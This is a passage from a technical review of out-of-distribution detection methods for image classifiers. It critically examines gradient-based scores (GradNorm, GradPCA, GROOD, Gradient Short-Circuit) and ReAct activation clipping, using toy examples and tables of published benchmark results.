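Lee and AlRegib propose that unfamiliar inputs produce large gradients because they require new features. Igoe and colleagues call this the feature-extraction hypothesis, and object that a gradient for one picture measures something much easier than learning to recognise it. Computing GradNorm amounts to taking a first step towards fitting a dataset that contains only that picture, with every label equally common. The network can fit this dataset without new features by giving every label the same probability for that picture, and it incurs no penalty for ruining its predictions on other pictures.

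Their BatchGrad score is meant to add such a penalty. It extends ExGrad's loss with one correctly labelled training image per class, so that a good solution must fit the new input and still classify familiar ones. If missing features caused the large gradients, the whole network's gradient should detect OOD inputs better than the last layer's. On the six small pairings, the last layer's gradient averaged 92.5% AUROC and the whole network's 78.7%. Igoe and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis does not explain why gradient scores work.

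The individual results make this conclusion less secure. On the CIFAR-10 network, the whole-network version did no better than chance, with AUROCs of 50.5% and 50.2%. On the other four pairings, it averaged 92.9%, compared with 92.8% for the last layer. The gap in the overall average therefore comes from one network, and the chance-level results there may point to a problem with the score itself.

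BatchGrad also hardly differs from ExGrad. With the last layer, their AUROCs are within about one point of each other on every pairing. This would be expected if the network already fits the added training pictures well, because their gradients would then be close to zero. A gradient describes the slope at the current weights, but predictions on familiar pictures get worse only after the weights move, so adding those pictures does not make the gradient reflect that damage.

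The simpler comparisons are better evidence against the hypothesis. Using the whole network instead of the last layer changed ExGrad's average AUROC from 92.5% to 92.6%. Across the seven gradient scores, the change ranged from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 1.1. These results, and the large drop that Huang and colleagues saw on ImageNet, give little reason to think that the size of the gradient reflects missing features. However, they concern only the total size, and a method might still use the pattern of gradients across layers.

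### Why familiar inputs might have larger feature norms

*T2FNorm* (2023) gives the simplest explanation of why the size of h alone should indicate familiarity. Active ReLU units mark the presence of features learned from the training data, so a picture without those features activates those units less.

The effect can appear even when training ignores vector length. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Multiple Semantic Label Representations* (2018) trained networks to output vectors pointing in the same direction as a word vector for the correct class. The loss depended only on the angle between the two vectors, but OOD inputs still produced shorter outputs. Misclassified ID inputs did too, which suggests that a detector based on length may also reject difficult ID inputs.

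Park, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, connect the L1 norm to a classifier's confidence. At the final layer, they replace each weight with +1 if it is positive and −1 otherwise. The logit for a class is then the sum of the activations with weight +1 minus the sum of those with weight −1. Since ReLU activations are never negative, this logit cannot exceed their L1 norm, and it equals the norm when every nonzero activation has weight +1 for that class.

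In the small network, the signs for class 1 are (+1, +1, +1, −1). A's logit for that class is 3, equal to its feature norm, and B gets a logit of 3 for class 2 in the same way. C activates features with conflicting signs, so its largest logit is only 1, although its norm is 2. Park and colleagues prove that the norm approaches the largest logit if training aligns the active features with the signs for the correct class. They assume that OOD inputs have sufficiently low logits. Training does not guarantee this alignment for OOD inputs, and a low logit can occur with a considerably larger norm, as in C.

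They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of labels, including random ones. The feature norm separated OOD inputs from the training images whenever the network had to tell classes apart, even with random labels, but not when every image had the same label. It separated OOD inputs from new ID images only when images sharing a label were also related in meaning. A useful feature norm therefore requires training that groups similar images, but not a particular set of class names.

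*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) describes a layer-by-layer mechanism. After training, a layer's weights respond strongly to only a small set of directions, and the representations of familiar inputs mostly lie along them. Kang and colleagues rotated handwritten digits and added noise to CIFAR-10 images. As the distortion increased, a smaller share of the representation lay along these directions, and the signal passing through the later layers shrank.

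When the signal shrinks, the output depends more on the network's biases. Kang and colleagues found that the biases tend to produce the prediction a network would make if it had to ignore its input. For a classifier, that prediction is the frequency of each class in the training data, which is uniform if the classes are equally common. A shrinking signal would therefore reduce both factors of GradNorm, the feature norm and the TV distance.

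The evidence for new classes is indirect, because these experiments mostly used altered inputs from familiar classes. Kang and colleagues also prove, for simplified ReLU networks, that outputs become small when a layer's representation leaves a narrow space. They do not prove that OOD inputs leave it, and they found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead the network.

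### Networks where the feature norm misleads

Other networks do not show the expected pattern. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with a contrastive loss, which trains the network to give pictures of the same class similar features, Park and colleagues found that the L1 feature norm had an AUROC of only 57.99%. Dividing the norm by the number of active features raised the AUROC to 92.32%. In that network, familiar pictures differed from unfamiliar ones mainly by activating fewer features.

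This correction has the opposite effect to the L0.3 norm, which gives higher scores to inputs that activate many features. On the small network, Park and colleagues' score is 1 for A, 3 for B and 0.5 for C, so B, the input with one extreme activation, ranks first. Each correction worked well on the network it was tested on, but neither result shows which one suits a new network. *DAVIS* (2026) examines the largest activation and finds a wider gap between the ID and OOD averages than for the mean activation. A wider gap improves detection only if the spread within each group does not grow just as much.

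In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) reject the general claim that OOD inputs have smaller feature norms. They report that the norms can be larger for OOD inputs in off-the-shelf ImageNet networks, and attribute the earlier observations mostly to simple networks with very long training. They also tested the Mahalanobis score on 44 networks after scaling every feature vector to the same length, which discards the norm. This improved detection on 41 of the networks and reduced the average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%. These results make the norm hard to recommend as a general sign that an input is in-distribution, but it could still help other scores. A small norm tends to make an input look in-distribution under the Mahalanobis score and OOD under GradNorm.

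The layer also matters. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) examined a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. OOD images produced large norms in the last block, where they were hard to separate from ID images, and small norms in the block before it. But when Park and colleagues used the same architecture and training images, the L1 norm of their last hidden layer had an average AUROC of 92.40%. Training details, or exactly where one measures the norm, can apparently change the result.

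GradNorm always treats a larger feature norm as a sign of familiarity, so it performs worse when unfamiliar inputs have larger norms than familiar ones. That could be why it scored below 50% on the DenseNet trained on house numbers, but confirming this would require testing U alone on that network.

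## Does the direction of a gradient help where its size does not?

A norm measures only a gradient's size, so two inputs can have gradients with equal norms that would change the network in different ways. Suppose a fourth input D to the small network has the feature vector (3, 0, 0, 0). Its logits are (3, 0, 0), the same as A's, and its activations also add up to 3, so MSP, the energy score and GradNorm are the same for both inputs. But A's gradient is nonzero in three columns of the weight table and D's only in the first, and the angle between them is about 55 degrees.

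A detector that uses gradient direction needs a reference for which directions are normal. GradPCA and GROOD learn this reference from the training data, which GradNorm does not need. Since the final-layer gradient depends only on h and the predicted probabilities, a method that uses its direction may just be a good score that could be computed from the forward pass alone.

### GradPCA: how much of a gradient lies in familiar directions

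Suppose that f is one output of the network, and a small training step moves the weights along the gradient of f for picture x_j. The output for another picture x_i then changes in proportion to the inner product of the two gradients:

Θ_ij = ⟨∇f(x_i), ∇f(x_j)⟩

The table of these products for all pairs of pictures is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). In a well-trained classifier, the entries tend to be large for two pictures of the same class and small for pictures of different classes, a pattern known as NTK alignment. This alignment implies that the gradients of familiar pictures lie close to a space with about one dimension per class, even though each gradient has one component per weight.

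Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *GradPCA*, turn this pattern into a detector. Before deployment, GradPCA computes the average gradient of each class from labelled training pictures and subtracts the overall average ḡ from each. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds perpendicular directions that describe how the class averages differ. With C classes, this takes only a C × C matrix, and the method keeps as many directions as it needs to cover 99% of the variation. If P denotes projection onto those directions, the score of a new input x is

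s(x) = ‖P(∇f(x) − ḡ)‖ / ‖∇f(x) − ḡ‖

This score is the cosine of the angle between the centred gradient and the familiar subspace. It is 1 when the centred gradient lies inside the subspace and 0 when it is perpendicular to the subspace. Dividing by the centred gradient's length removes its size from the score.

Seleznova and colleagues also prove that if the gradients of all ID inputs lie in a subspace, then any input whose gradient lies outside it must be OOD, provided that the gradient varies continuously around that input. An OOD input may well have a gradient inside the subspace, so the theorem can't be used to show that an input is ID. A second theorem allows for errors in estimating the subspace, but it can be used to identify OOD inputs only if the error in the covariance matrix is below a third of that matrix's smallest nonzero eigenvalue.

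By default, GradPCA uses only the gradient with respect to the final layer's weights. It differentiates a single output f, which the paper variously describes as the largest logit, the average logit and the sum of the logits. If f is the average or the sum, every row of the gradient table is h up to a constant, so GradPCA becomes PCA on the class averages of h. If f is the largest logit, the table has h in the predicted class's row and zeros elsewhere. Neither version needs a backward pass. With the largest logit, the gradients of two inputs with different predicted classes are perpendicular whatever the network has learned, so part of the alignment at this layer is there by construction.

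Suppose the class averages of h in the small network are (1, 1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0, 0). With averaged logits, A scores 1 and D scores 0.44, so GradPCA detects D, which the size-based scores missed. But B and C also score 1, because both are combinations of the class averages. GradPCA therefore misses both, including C, the only unfamiliar input that GradNorm ranked below A.

### Results on shared networks

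Seleznova and colleagues tested GradPCA and many other scores on the same trained networks. The table compares GradPCA with the best forward-pass score on each network. "Pretrained" networks were trained on a larger image collection before fine-tuning on the ID data. The figures are percentages averaged over the OOD sets.

| ID data and network | GradPCA: AUROC | GradPCA: FPR95 | Best forward-pass score | AUROC | FPR95 |
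|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, pretrained ResNetV2-50 | 95.96 | 20.15 | KNN | 98.95 | 4.85 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 92.85 | 36.82 | NCI | 95.25 | 21.74 |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained ResNetV2-50 | 94.01 | 27.87 | DICE | 93.20 | 28.30 |
| ImageNet, pretrained ResNetV2-101 | 82.10 | 66.22 | Kernel PCA | 78.77 | 56.07 |
| ImageNet, ResNetV2-50 | 90.22 | 36.62 | DICE | 91.72 | 29.36 |
| ImageNet, pretrained ViT-B/16 | 91.42 | 39.84 | DICE | 90.55 | 41.47 |

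KNN measures the distance from h to its nearest neighbours among the training features. NCI measures how far the centred h extends along the predicted class's weights, DICE computes the logits with only part of the final layer's weights, and kernel PCA applies PCA to a nonlinear transformation of h. (The table leaves kernel PCA out for the two pretrained CIFAR networks, because the paper prints almost the same row of figures for both, which must be a copying error in at least one.)

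GradPCA has a higher AUROC than the best rival on three of the six networks. On one of those, the pretrained ResNetV2-101, it accepts ten percentage points more of the OOD images than that rival at the 95% threshold. But picking the best rival after seeing the results is a harsh test, and Seleznova and colleagues mainly claim that GradPCA is consistent, which the evidence supports better. KNN's AUROC falls to 61.31% on the ImageNet ResNetV2-50, and DICE's falls to 34.72% on the pretrained CIFAR-10 network. Each rival ran with the same settings throughout, which may explain some of these low scores.

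None of these comparisons isolates the effect of using gradients. The closest is with ordinary PCA on h, which GradPCA outperforms on all five networks where both were tested, by up to 7.2 AUROC points. But the two methods also differ in how they find directions and how they compute scores. If GradPCA averages the logits by default, it is itself a form of PCA on h, and those other differences must account for the whole gain.

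Gradients from earlier layers are more interesting because the simple rewriting no longer works for them. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-34, using the third block of layers instead of the final layer raised the AUROC from 92.9% to 96.4%. On the pretrained CIFAR-100 network, gradients from one unit of the third block reached 97.2%, compared with 94.0% for the default. These results are the best sign so far that gradients might contribute information of their own. But the next unit in that block reached only 83.0%, and the layers that worked well differed between networks. Choosing a layer therefore requires OOD examples, and the layers here were chosen using the test sets. The experiments also lack a fair control, which would apply PCA to the activations of the same early layer.

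### GROOD: the pull on an imaginary class

*GROOD* (El Araby, Sahoo and colleagues, 2025) takes the gradient with respect to a point in feature space instead of the network's weights. It averages the feature vectors of each training class to get class prototypes μ_1 to μ_C, then adds another prototype, μ_ood, to represent out-of-distribution inputs.

GROOD builds μ_ood without real OOD data. It runs training images through the network's first block, then mixes each image's activations in equal parts with the average activations of the class that the network ranks second for that image. The remaining layers turn these mixtures into feature vectors. GROOD discards the vectors closest to the class prototypes and averages the rest to get μ_ood.

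The logits are now negative distances, −‖h − μ_k‖, with one for each class and one for the OOD prototype. Softmax turns them into C + 1 probabilities, of which q(h) belongs to the OOD prototype. For a loss that treats the input as belonging to any of the known classes, the gradient with respect to μ_ood is

G(h) = q(h) · (h − μ_ood) / ‖h − μ_ood‖

The gradient G(h) has length q(h) and points from the OOD prototype towards the input. The score is the distance from G(h) to the nearest gradient of a training picture, and a larger distance means a more unfamiliar input.

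El Araby and colleagues give this closed form, so the score can be computed without backpropagation. GROOD is a nearest-neighbour method on transformed features. The formula also limits how much direction can help. By the triangle inequality, the score can't exceed q(h) plus the smallest q among the training pictures. An OOD input that lands very close to a class prototype has a small q and so a low score, wherever its gradient points. Direction helps by keeping the score low for inputs whose gradients are large but resemble those of some training pictures.

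An experiment on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 comes close to measuring this. The L1 norm of G(h) alone had an AUROC of 89.35% on near-OOD data and 92.4% on far-OOD data. The full method reached 91.16% and 93.8%. The nearest-neighbour search thus adds one to two points to what the size already achieves. (The comparison is slightly impure, since only the L2 norm equals q exactly.)

The main results use the OpenOOD benchmark's networks, so all methods share the same networks. The table gives AUROC, in per cent, for GROOD and two scores that use plain features.

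| ID data | Near-OOD: GROOD | KNN | NCI | Far-OOD: GROOD | KNN | NCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.16 | 90.64 | 88.8 | 93.8 | 92.96 | 91.26 |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.9 | 80.18 | 81.0 | 84.44 | 82.40 | 81.3 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.4 | 81.57 | 83.5 | 92.19 | 93.16 | 93.7 |
| ImageNet-1k | 78.91 | 71.10 | 78.6 | 94.8 | 90.18 | 95.5 |

GROOD beats KNN in six of the eight comparisons, by a wide margin on ImageNet-1k. KNN is the natural control because it also searches for nearest neighbours but uses h directly. GROOD does better than NCI, which needs no search, in four comparisons and worse in the other four.

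The position of the OOD prototype matters at least as much as the choice of method. El Araby and colleagues tested GROOD on near-OOD data for ImageNet-1k and got an AUROC of 71.25% with the prototype at the mean of the class prototypes, 75.23% with one built from random noise and 83.5% with one built from artificially corrupted images. The AUROC rose to 91.0% when they used 100 images from the OOD test set, which would not be available in practice. This suggests that much of GROOD's remaining error comes from a poorly placed prototype.

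### Gradient Short-Circuit: removing the features a prediction depends on

The third method uses a gradient to decide which features to edit, then computes an ordinary score. In *Gradient Short-Circuit*, Gu, Qiao and Li (2025) assume that a classifier's high confidence on an OOD input often depends on a few features, while its confidence on a familiar input depends on many. Removing the most influential features should therefore reduce confidence more on the OOD input.

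The method runs the network once and takes the logit of the predicted class c. It computes the gradient of that logit with respect to the features and sets to zero the 5% of features with the largest absolute slopes. Running the later layers again on the edited features h′ would take time, so the method estimates the new logits to first order:

f′ ≈ f + J(h′ − h)

Here J is the table of slopes of every logit with respect to every feature. The energy score of f′ is the detection score.

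In the experiments on convolutional networks, the edited features are the penultimate activations, and at that layer f = Wh + b. J is simply W, and the estimate is exact. The gradient of the predicted class's logit is row c of W, which the network has already stored. The whole method reduces to

f′_k = f_k − Σ_{i∈M} W_ki h_i

where M contains the 5% of features with the largest |W_ci|. It requires no gradient computation. M is also the same for every input that the network assigns to class c, familiar or not. Gu and colleagues motivate the method by observing that gradients are orderly around ID inputs and erratic around OOD inputs. At this layer, though, two inputs with the same predicted class have exactly the same gradient, so any success must come from their activations.

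ReAct clips features with large activations, whereas Gradient Short-Circuit removes features with large absolute weights. On the small network, removing one feature lowers A's energy score from 3.09 to 2.24. B loses its only active feature and drops to 1.10, and C drops to 1.68, so A now ranks above both. But a familiar member of class 2 that activates only the fourth feature would also drop to 1.10, so the edit helps only if familiar classes spread their evidence across several features. Selecting by absolute weight can also remove features that count against the predicted class, which raises its logit.

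Gu and colleagues tested the edit on DenseNet-101 networks against the natural control, the energy score without the edit. The edit cut the average FPR95 from 26.55% to 7.91% with CIFAR-10 as the ID data, and from 68.45% to 23.15% with CIFAR-100. These very large gains would be the strongest evidence for the three methods if the published figures were more reliable. In a separate test of design choices, the same default setting has an FPR95 of 25.75% on CIFAR-100, but the main results list that figure for a combination with another method. On ImageNet, the ResNet-50 figures for MSP, ODIN, energy and ReAct are identical to those for a MobileNetV2, including the standard deviations, so the ResNet-50 comparison cannot be used to measure the gain over those scores.

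### When the larger gradient belongs to the unknown class

Chen (2025), in *Open Set Domain Adaptation with Vision-language models via Gradient-aware Separation*, used CLIP to separate known from unknown classes in pictures of a new style, such as clip art after training on photographs. CLIP has one encoder for pictures and one for text. It classifies a picture by comparing its vector z with a text vector v_k for each class, such as the vector for "a photo of a dog". Chen replaced the words before the class name with learnable vectors w, called a prompt, and left the picture encoder unchanged.

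Chen took GradNorm's loss D and computed its gradient with respect to the prompt. The norm was larger for unknown classes, the reverse of what GradNorm assumes. Apart from a constant temperature factor, the chain rule gives

∂D/∂w = Σ_k (p_k − 1/C) J_kᵀ z

where J_k now contains the slopes of the text vector v_k with respect to the prompt. Without J_k, these would be the same products as in GradNorm, with z in place of h.

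According to Chen, the extra factor J_k causes the reversal. For a familiar picture, the classifier usually gives one class a probability near 0.99, so only one term of the sum is large. For an unknown picture, it may give three classes about 0.3 each, so more terms are clearly different from zero, and multiplying by J_k amplifies the effect.

This explanation is incomplete. For a fixed z, the gradient is a linear function of the probabilities plus a constant, so the gradient for a prediction split among three classes is the weighted average of the gradients for three fully confident predictions. An average of vectors can't be longer than the longest of them, so spreading out a prediction does not by itself enlarge the norm. The reversal also requires that J_kᵀ z be relatively small when a picture matches its class, or relatively large when it matches none. Either could be true of a trained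 prompt, but Chen does not measure these sizes.

The prompt and class names are the same for every picture, so the J_k are constant too. Once they are computed, each picture's gradient norm depends only on z and p. So even here, the backward pass adds fixed weights but no new information about the picture.

Chen reports no AUROC or FPR95 for the gradient norm, so we don't know whether it outperforms a forward-pass score on this network. Chen uses the norm only to sort pictures for further training, and every final test uses the MSP. Averaged over twelve pairs of picture styles, the AUROC was 86.97% for unmodified CLIP and 86.05% for the variant that also trained on the pictures sorted as unknown. The reversal still suggests that the sign of GradNorm's score may not hold when the gradient is taken with respect to other parameters.

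### Running costs

MSP takes essentially one forward pass, so its running time is the unit of time here. Seleznova and colleagues timed GradPCA on batches of 128 images, while Gu and colleagues timed single images.

| Method | ID data and network | Time relative to MSP |
|---|---|---|
| GradPCA | CIFAR-10, ResNetV2-50 | 1.1 |
| GradPCA | CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 2.3 |
| GradPCA | CIFAR-100, ResNetV2-50 | 1.4 |
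| GradPCA | ImageNet, ResNetV2-50 | 3.7 |
| GradPCA | ImageNet, ResNetV2-101 | 4.5 |
| Gradient Short-Circuit | CIFAR-100, DenseNet-101 | 2.0 |
| ReAct | CIFAR-100, DenseNet-101 | 1.1 |
| ODIN | CIFAR-100, DenseNet-101 | 3.1 |

The GradPCA ratios are rough because GradPCA and MSP ran in different software frameworks. Gradient Short-Circuit takes twice as long as a forward pass because its implementation computes gradients. Reading the weights directly instead should bring its running time close to ReAct's.

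El Araby and colleagues compare GROOD's running time only with KNN's. Scoring the CIFAR-10 test sets took 130 seconds with GROOD and 434 with KNN. They attribute the difference to GROOD's approximate search index, which KNN could also use. GROOD also has to store a gradient for every training image.

GradPCA first needs a pass through the training data, which took about 90 minutes for ImageNet on one graphics card. Using 10% of the training images would be enough, since that gave an AUROC of 90.3%, compared with 90.2% for all of them. Storing the directions for ImageNet can take up to 7.5 GB, because each has about two million entries, one per weight of the final layer. With averaged logits, Seleznova and colleagues could get the same score from directions with 2,048 entries each, which would take about 8 MB.

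## How does clipping high activations separate unfamiliar inputs?

ReAct changes the feature vector before the final layer uses it. Sun and colleagues observed that pictures of unknown classes can drive a few penultimate activations of an ImageNet network far above their usual level. A few such values are enough to produce a large logit, and with it a confident prediction. ReAct therefore caps every activation at the same upper limit c and recomputes the logits:

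h̄_i = min(h_i, c)

f̄ = Wh̄ + b

A detector can then compute any logit-based score from f̄. Sun and colleagues use the energy score by default. Clipping leaves the network's weights unchanged and adds one comparison per feature. Before 2021, some networks were already trained with ReLU6, a variant of ReLU with an upper limit. ReAct instead adds the cap after training.

On the small network, a limit of c = 1 changes the scores as follows. Input D has the feature vector (3, 0, 0, 0).

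| Input | Clipped features | Logits | MSP before | MSP after | Energy before | Energy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 1, 0) | (3, 0, 0) | 0.91 | 0.91 | 3.09 | 3.09 |
| B | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | 0.91 | 0.58 | 3.09 | 1.55 |
| C | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (1.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.63 | 0.63 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| D | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 0.91 | 0.58 | 3.09 | 1.55 |

Clipping breaks the tie between A and B. It reduces the only active feature of B and D by two thirds, while A and C keep their scores because none of their activations is above 1. Any threshold between 1.96 and 3.09 now separates A, the familiar input, from the other three. But the limit must not be so low that it reduces ordinary activations. With c = 0.5, A's energy score would fall to 1.87, below C's.

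Clipping also limits the problem Hein and colleagues described, in which the top probability can come arbitrarily close to 100%. If no feature is negative, clipping prevents this because the logit of class k cannot exceed b_k plus c times the sum of that class's positive weights. An input can still score highly by activating many features. For example, multiplying C by ten and then clipping gives (1, 1, 1, 1), with an energy score of 3.17, slightly above A's.

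### Choosing the limit

Activations have different scales in different networks, so Sun and colleagues set the clipping limit c at a percentile p of the ID activations. With p = 90, 90% of the ID activations lie below the limit, which is c = 1.00 on their ResNet-50. In a network with 512 features, clipping at p = 90 changes about 51 of them even in an average ID picture, which reduces accuracy somewhat if the network also classifies from the clipped values.

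To choose p without real OOD images, Sun and colleagues generated noise images by drawing each pixel value from a standard normal distribution. They tried seven percentiles between 10 and 99 and kept 90, which gave the lowest FPR95 on the noise. They also checked that noise produces the same kind of uneven, high activations as their real OOD sets. The choice worked well, because 90 was also the best of the seven on the real test sets. However, this result comes from one network, and a noise image looks nothing like a photograph of an unknown plant. *Catalyst* (2026), a later method that also clips, still sets c by percentile but tunes p on ID photographs with added noise.

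Software does not always base the limit on the network's own activations. In pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.react*, the default limit is a fixed 1.0. This matches the ResNet-50 value, but it would clip nothing on a network with much smaller activations and nearly everything on one with much larger activations. The scio library instead computes the limit from a percentile, the 90th by default.

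### A model of the activations

Sun and colleagues support the method with a simple probability model. They treat each ID activation as a draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and replace negative draws with zero, as a ReLU would.

To model OOD activations, they first averaged each unit's activation over the images in each of the four OOD sets. The averages had a long right tail, meaning some units were typically far more active than the rest. They model the pooled activations as a bell curve whose halves have different widths, (1 + ε)σ on the left and (1 − ε)σ on the right, so a negative ε stretches the right half. They again set negative draws to zero.

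Clipping removes only what lies above c, so the mean falls by the average excess over the limit. For c above μ, this is

R = (1 − ε)² σ φ(t) − (1 − ε)(c − μ)(1 − Φ(t))

t = (c − μ) / ((1 − ε)σ)

φ is the density of the standard normal distribution, and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below t. Sun and colleagues use μ = 0.5 and c = 1 in their illustration. With those values, σ = 0.5 and no skew, t = 1, φ(t) = 0.242 and 1 − Φ(t) = 0.159, so R = 0.5 × 0.242 − 0.5 × 0.159 = 0.04. The table adds two wider distributions and the means computed from the same model.

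| Modelled activations | Mean before clipping | Reduction R | Mean after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID: σ = 0.5, ε = 0 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| OOD, wider: σ = 1, ε = 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| OOD, wider and skewed: σ = 1, ε = −0.4 | 1.18 | 0.48 | 0.70 |

Clipping reduces OOD activations about five times as much as ID activations if the OOD activations are only wider, and nearly twelve times as much if they are also skewed. Sun and colleagues conclude that clipping affects OOD inputs more severely. This is correct within the model, but it is close to an assumption, since a distribution with more of its mass above the limit must lose more when clipped.

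A bigger problem for the explanation is that, after clipping, the modelled OOD activations are still at least as high on average as the ID activations. The model gives both groups the same centre, so a wider or more skewed distribution can only have a higher mean. *VRA* (Xu, Lian and colleagues, 2023) states that ReAct increases the ID mean minus the OOD mean. With these values, that difference does increase, but only from −0.16 to 0 without skew and from −0.64 to −0.20 with it. Clipping removes some or all of the ID inputs' disadvantage, but nothing in the model would make them score higher than OOD inputs. Explaining that requires looking at how the features combine with the weights.

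### The step from activations to logits

If clipping lowers every feature's mean by δ more for OOD inputs than for ID inputs, it lowers the logit of class k by an extra δ Σ_i W_ki. When the weights of every class have a positive sum, every logit falls further for OOD inputs, and so does the energy score. Sun and colleagues say one can assume positive sums without loss of generality, because adding a positive constant to all the weights leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged.

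The energy score does change, however, because adding a constant a to every weight raises every logit by a times the sum of the features. After clipping, the energy score becomes

log Σ_k exp(f̄_k) + a Σ_i min(h_i, c)

This is a different detection score because it includes the L1 norm of the clipped features. On the small network, a = 1 would help, raising A from 3.09 to 6.09 but B only from 1.55 to 2.55. In the probability model, however, the sum of the clipped features is at least as large for OOD inputs as for ID inputs, so the extra term would bring no average advantage, and the assumption could make the energy score worse at separating them.

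The constant does not affect MSP, but the conclusion is of little use for that score. The change in MSP depends on whether the top logit falls further than the others, and positive weight sums do not determine that.

Sun and colleagues describe positive sums as sufficient but not necessary, and their main experiments use the original weights. They also report that adding the constant and then clipping improves detection, but they give no figures, so it is unclear how much of the improvement, if any, came from the constant.

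A normally trained network is unlikely to have positive sums for every class. With one-hot training targets, the slopes of the loss with respect to the logits sum to zero across the classes, so a step of ordinary gradient descent cannot change the total of the weights that connect one feature to all the classes. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) derives this as a conservation law from the fact that adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged. *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) proves that a softmax layer has no other independent conserved quantities, and that these totals are zero at the optimum if training includes weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero.

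If each feature's weights sum to zero over the classes, then all the entries of W sum to zero, so the sums for the individual classes cannot all be positive. With the same δ for every feature, the average logit would fall no further for OOD inputs than for ID inputs.

### Where the large activations count

A more convincing explanation does not assume that every feature loses the same extra amount. The original observation concerned a few unusually large activations, whose effect depends on the weights attached to those features. Let e_i be the amount by which activation i exceeds the limit, or zero if it does not. Clipping lowers the logit of class k by Σ_i W_ki e_i. When the prediction is confident, the energy score is close to the top logit, so the change in the score depends mostly on the weights of the predicted class.

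The network predicts the class with the largest weighted sum, so an unusually high activation favours classes that give it a large positive weight. The predicted class therefore tends to give that activation a positive weight, and clipping the excess tends to lower the top logit. For B, the excess of 2 in the fourth feature has a weight of 1 for class 2, so clipping it lowers the top logit by 2. The larger sum of class 1's weights doesn't affect this. The drop is not guaranteed for every input, but it depends on the same weights that produce the detector's score.

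Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Feature-Shaping Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, split the range of a ResNet-50's activation values into 100 intervals and, for each picture, added up what the features in each interval contributed to the largest logit. They averaged these contributions separately for ImageNet and iNaturalist pictures, then calculated the multiplier for each interval that would best separate the two average logits. ReAct multiplies an activation h_i by 1 if it is at or below the limit c, and by c/h_i if it is above. The calculated multipliers also reduce high activations, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that ReAct approximates the optimum.

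In a related test, keeping a single interval, which in effect removes only the highest and lowest 0.1% of activation values, greatly improved detection over the plain energy score. The lowest values can contribute little to a logit, so this is good evidence that a very small number of extremely high activations cause much of the energy score's detection error on this network.

The calculation assumes that the predicted class stays the same after the edit, which Zhao and colleagues checked separately. "Optimal" refers only to the difference between two averages. They point out that multiplying all features by a large number would increase that difference without improving detection, so they fix the overall size of the multipliers. The overlap between ID and OOD scores also depends on how widely each group's scores spread. *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (2022)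 uses this spread to explain the benefit of truncation. Keeping features within their typical range reduces the variance of the scores but introduces a bias, because it discards some real information.

Clipping can also be justified without assuming a skewed OOD distribution. In *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2025) searched for the edit to a single feature that makes its ID and OOD distributions most different, while penalising the information the edited feature keeps about the original. They tried three kinds of OOD distribution, including a normal distribution as wide as the ID one but with a different centre. When the penalty was strong, the best edit levelled off at high values in all three cases, much like ReAct. They suggest that an assumption of normally distributed OOD activations may be implicit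 in ReAct. Their analysis treats features as independent and leaves out the final layer's weights, so it is better evidence for the shape of the edit than for any explanation of why the energy score improves.

### Detection results in 2021

Sun and colleagues' main experiment used the ResNet-50 and the four OOD sets from the ImageNet test. The table shows the energy score's results with and without clipping, as percentages.

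| OOD set | Energy: FPR95 | ReAct: FPR95 | Energy: AUROC | ReAct: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 55.72 | 20.38 | 89.95 | 96.22 |
| SUN | 59.26 | 24.20 | 85.89 | 94.20 |
| Places | 64.92 | 33.85 | 82.86 | 91.58 |
| Textures | 53.72 | 47.30 | 85.99 | 89.80 |
| Average | 58.41 | 31.43 | 86.17 | 92.95 |

Clipping nearly halves the share of OOD pictures that the detector accepts. The whole gain comes from clipping, since the network and the score are otherwise the same. The accepted share falls by 31 to 35 points on the plants and outdoor scenes but by only six on Textures. Zhao and colleagues later repeated the comparison on a ResNet-50 with eight OOD sets, including these four collections. FPR95 fell from 60.97% to 42.29%, a smaller but still large improvement.

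On MobileNet-v2, a lighter network for mobile devices, clipping lowered the average FPR95 from 62.39% to 45.02% and raised the AUROC from 84.91% to 89.47%. Textures had the largest fall in FPR95, almost 20 points, so the small gain on Textures with the ResNet-50 cannot be due to the pictures alone.

These results are much better than GradNorm's average FPR95 of 54.70%, but GradNorm's figure comes from a different network, a ResNetv2-101. Xu and colleagues ran ReAct on that architecture and reported an average FPR95 of 67.30% and an AUROC of 83.27%, compared with 71.03% and 82.74% for energy. Their energy figures match those of Huang and colleagues exactly, which suggests the comparison with GradNorm is fair. On this network, GradNorm beats ReAct by more than 12 points of FPR95. Xu and colleagues were proposing a rival method and had less reason to tune ReAct, but the ranking of GradNorm and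 ReAct depends on the network.

For the smaller CIFAR images, Sun and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and another on CIFAR-100, and tested both on six OOD sets. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, ReAct lowered the energy score's average FPR95 only from 35.60% to 32.91%. FPR95 fell on four of the OOD sets and rose on two, with the largest rise on cropped LSUN scenes, from 10.19% to 16.99%. With CIFAR-100, the average fell from 71.93% to 59.61%, although FPR95 again rose on the cropped scenes.

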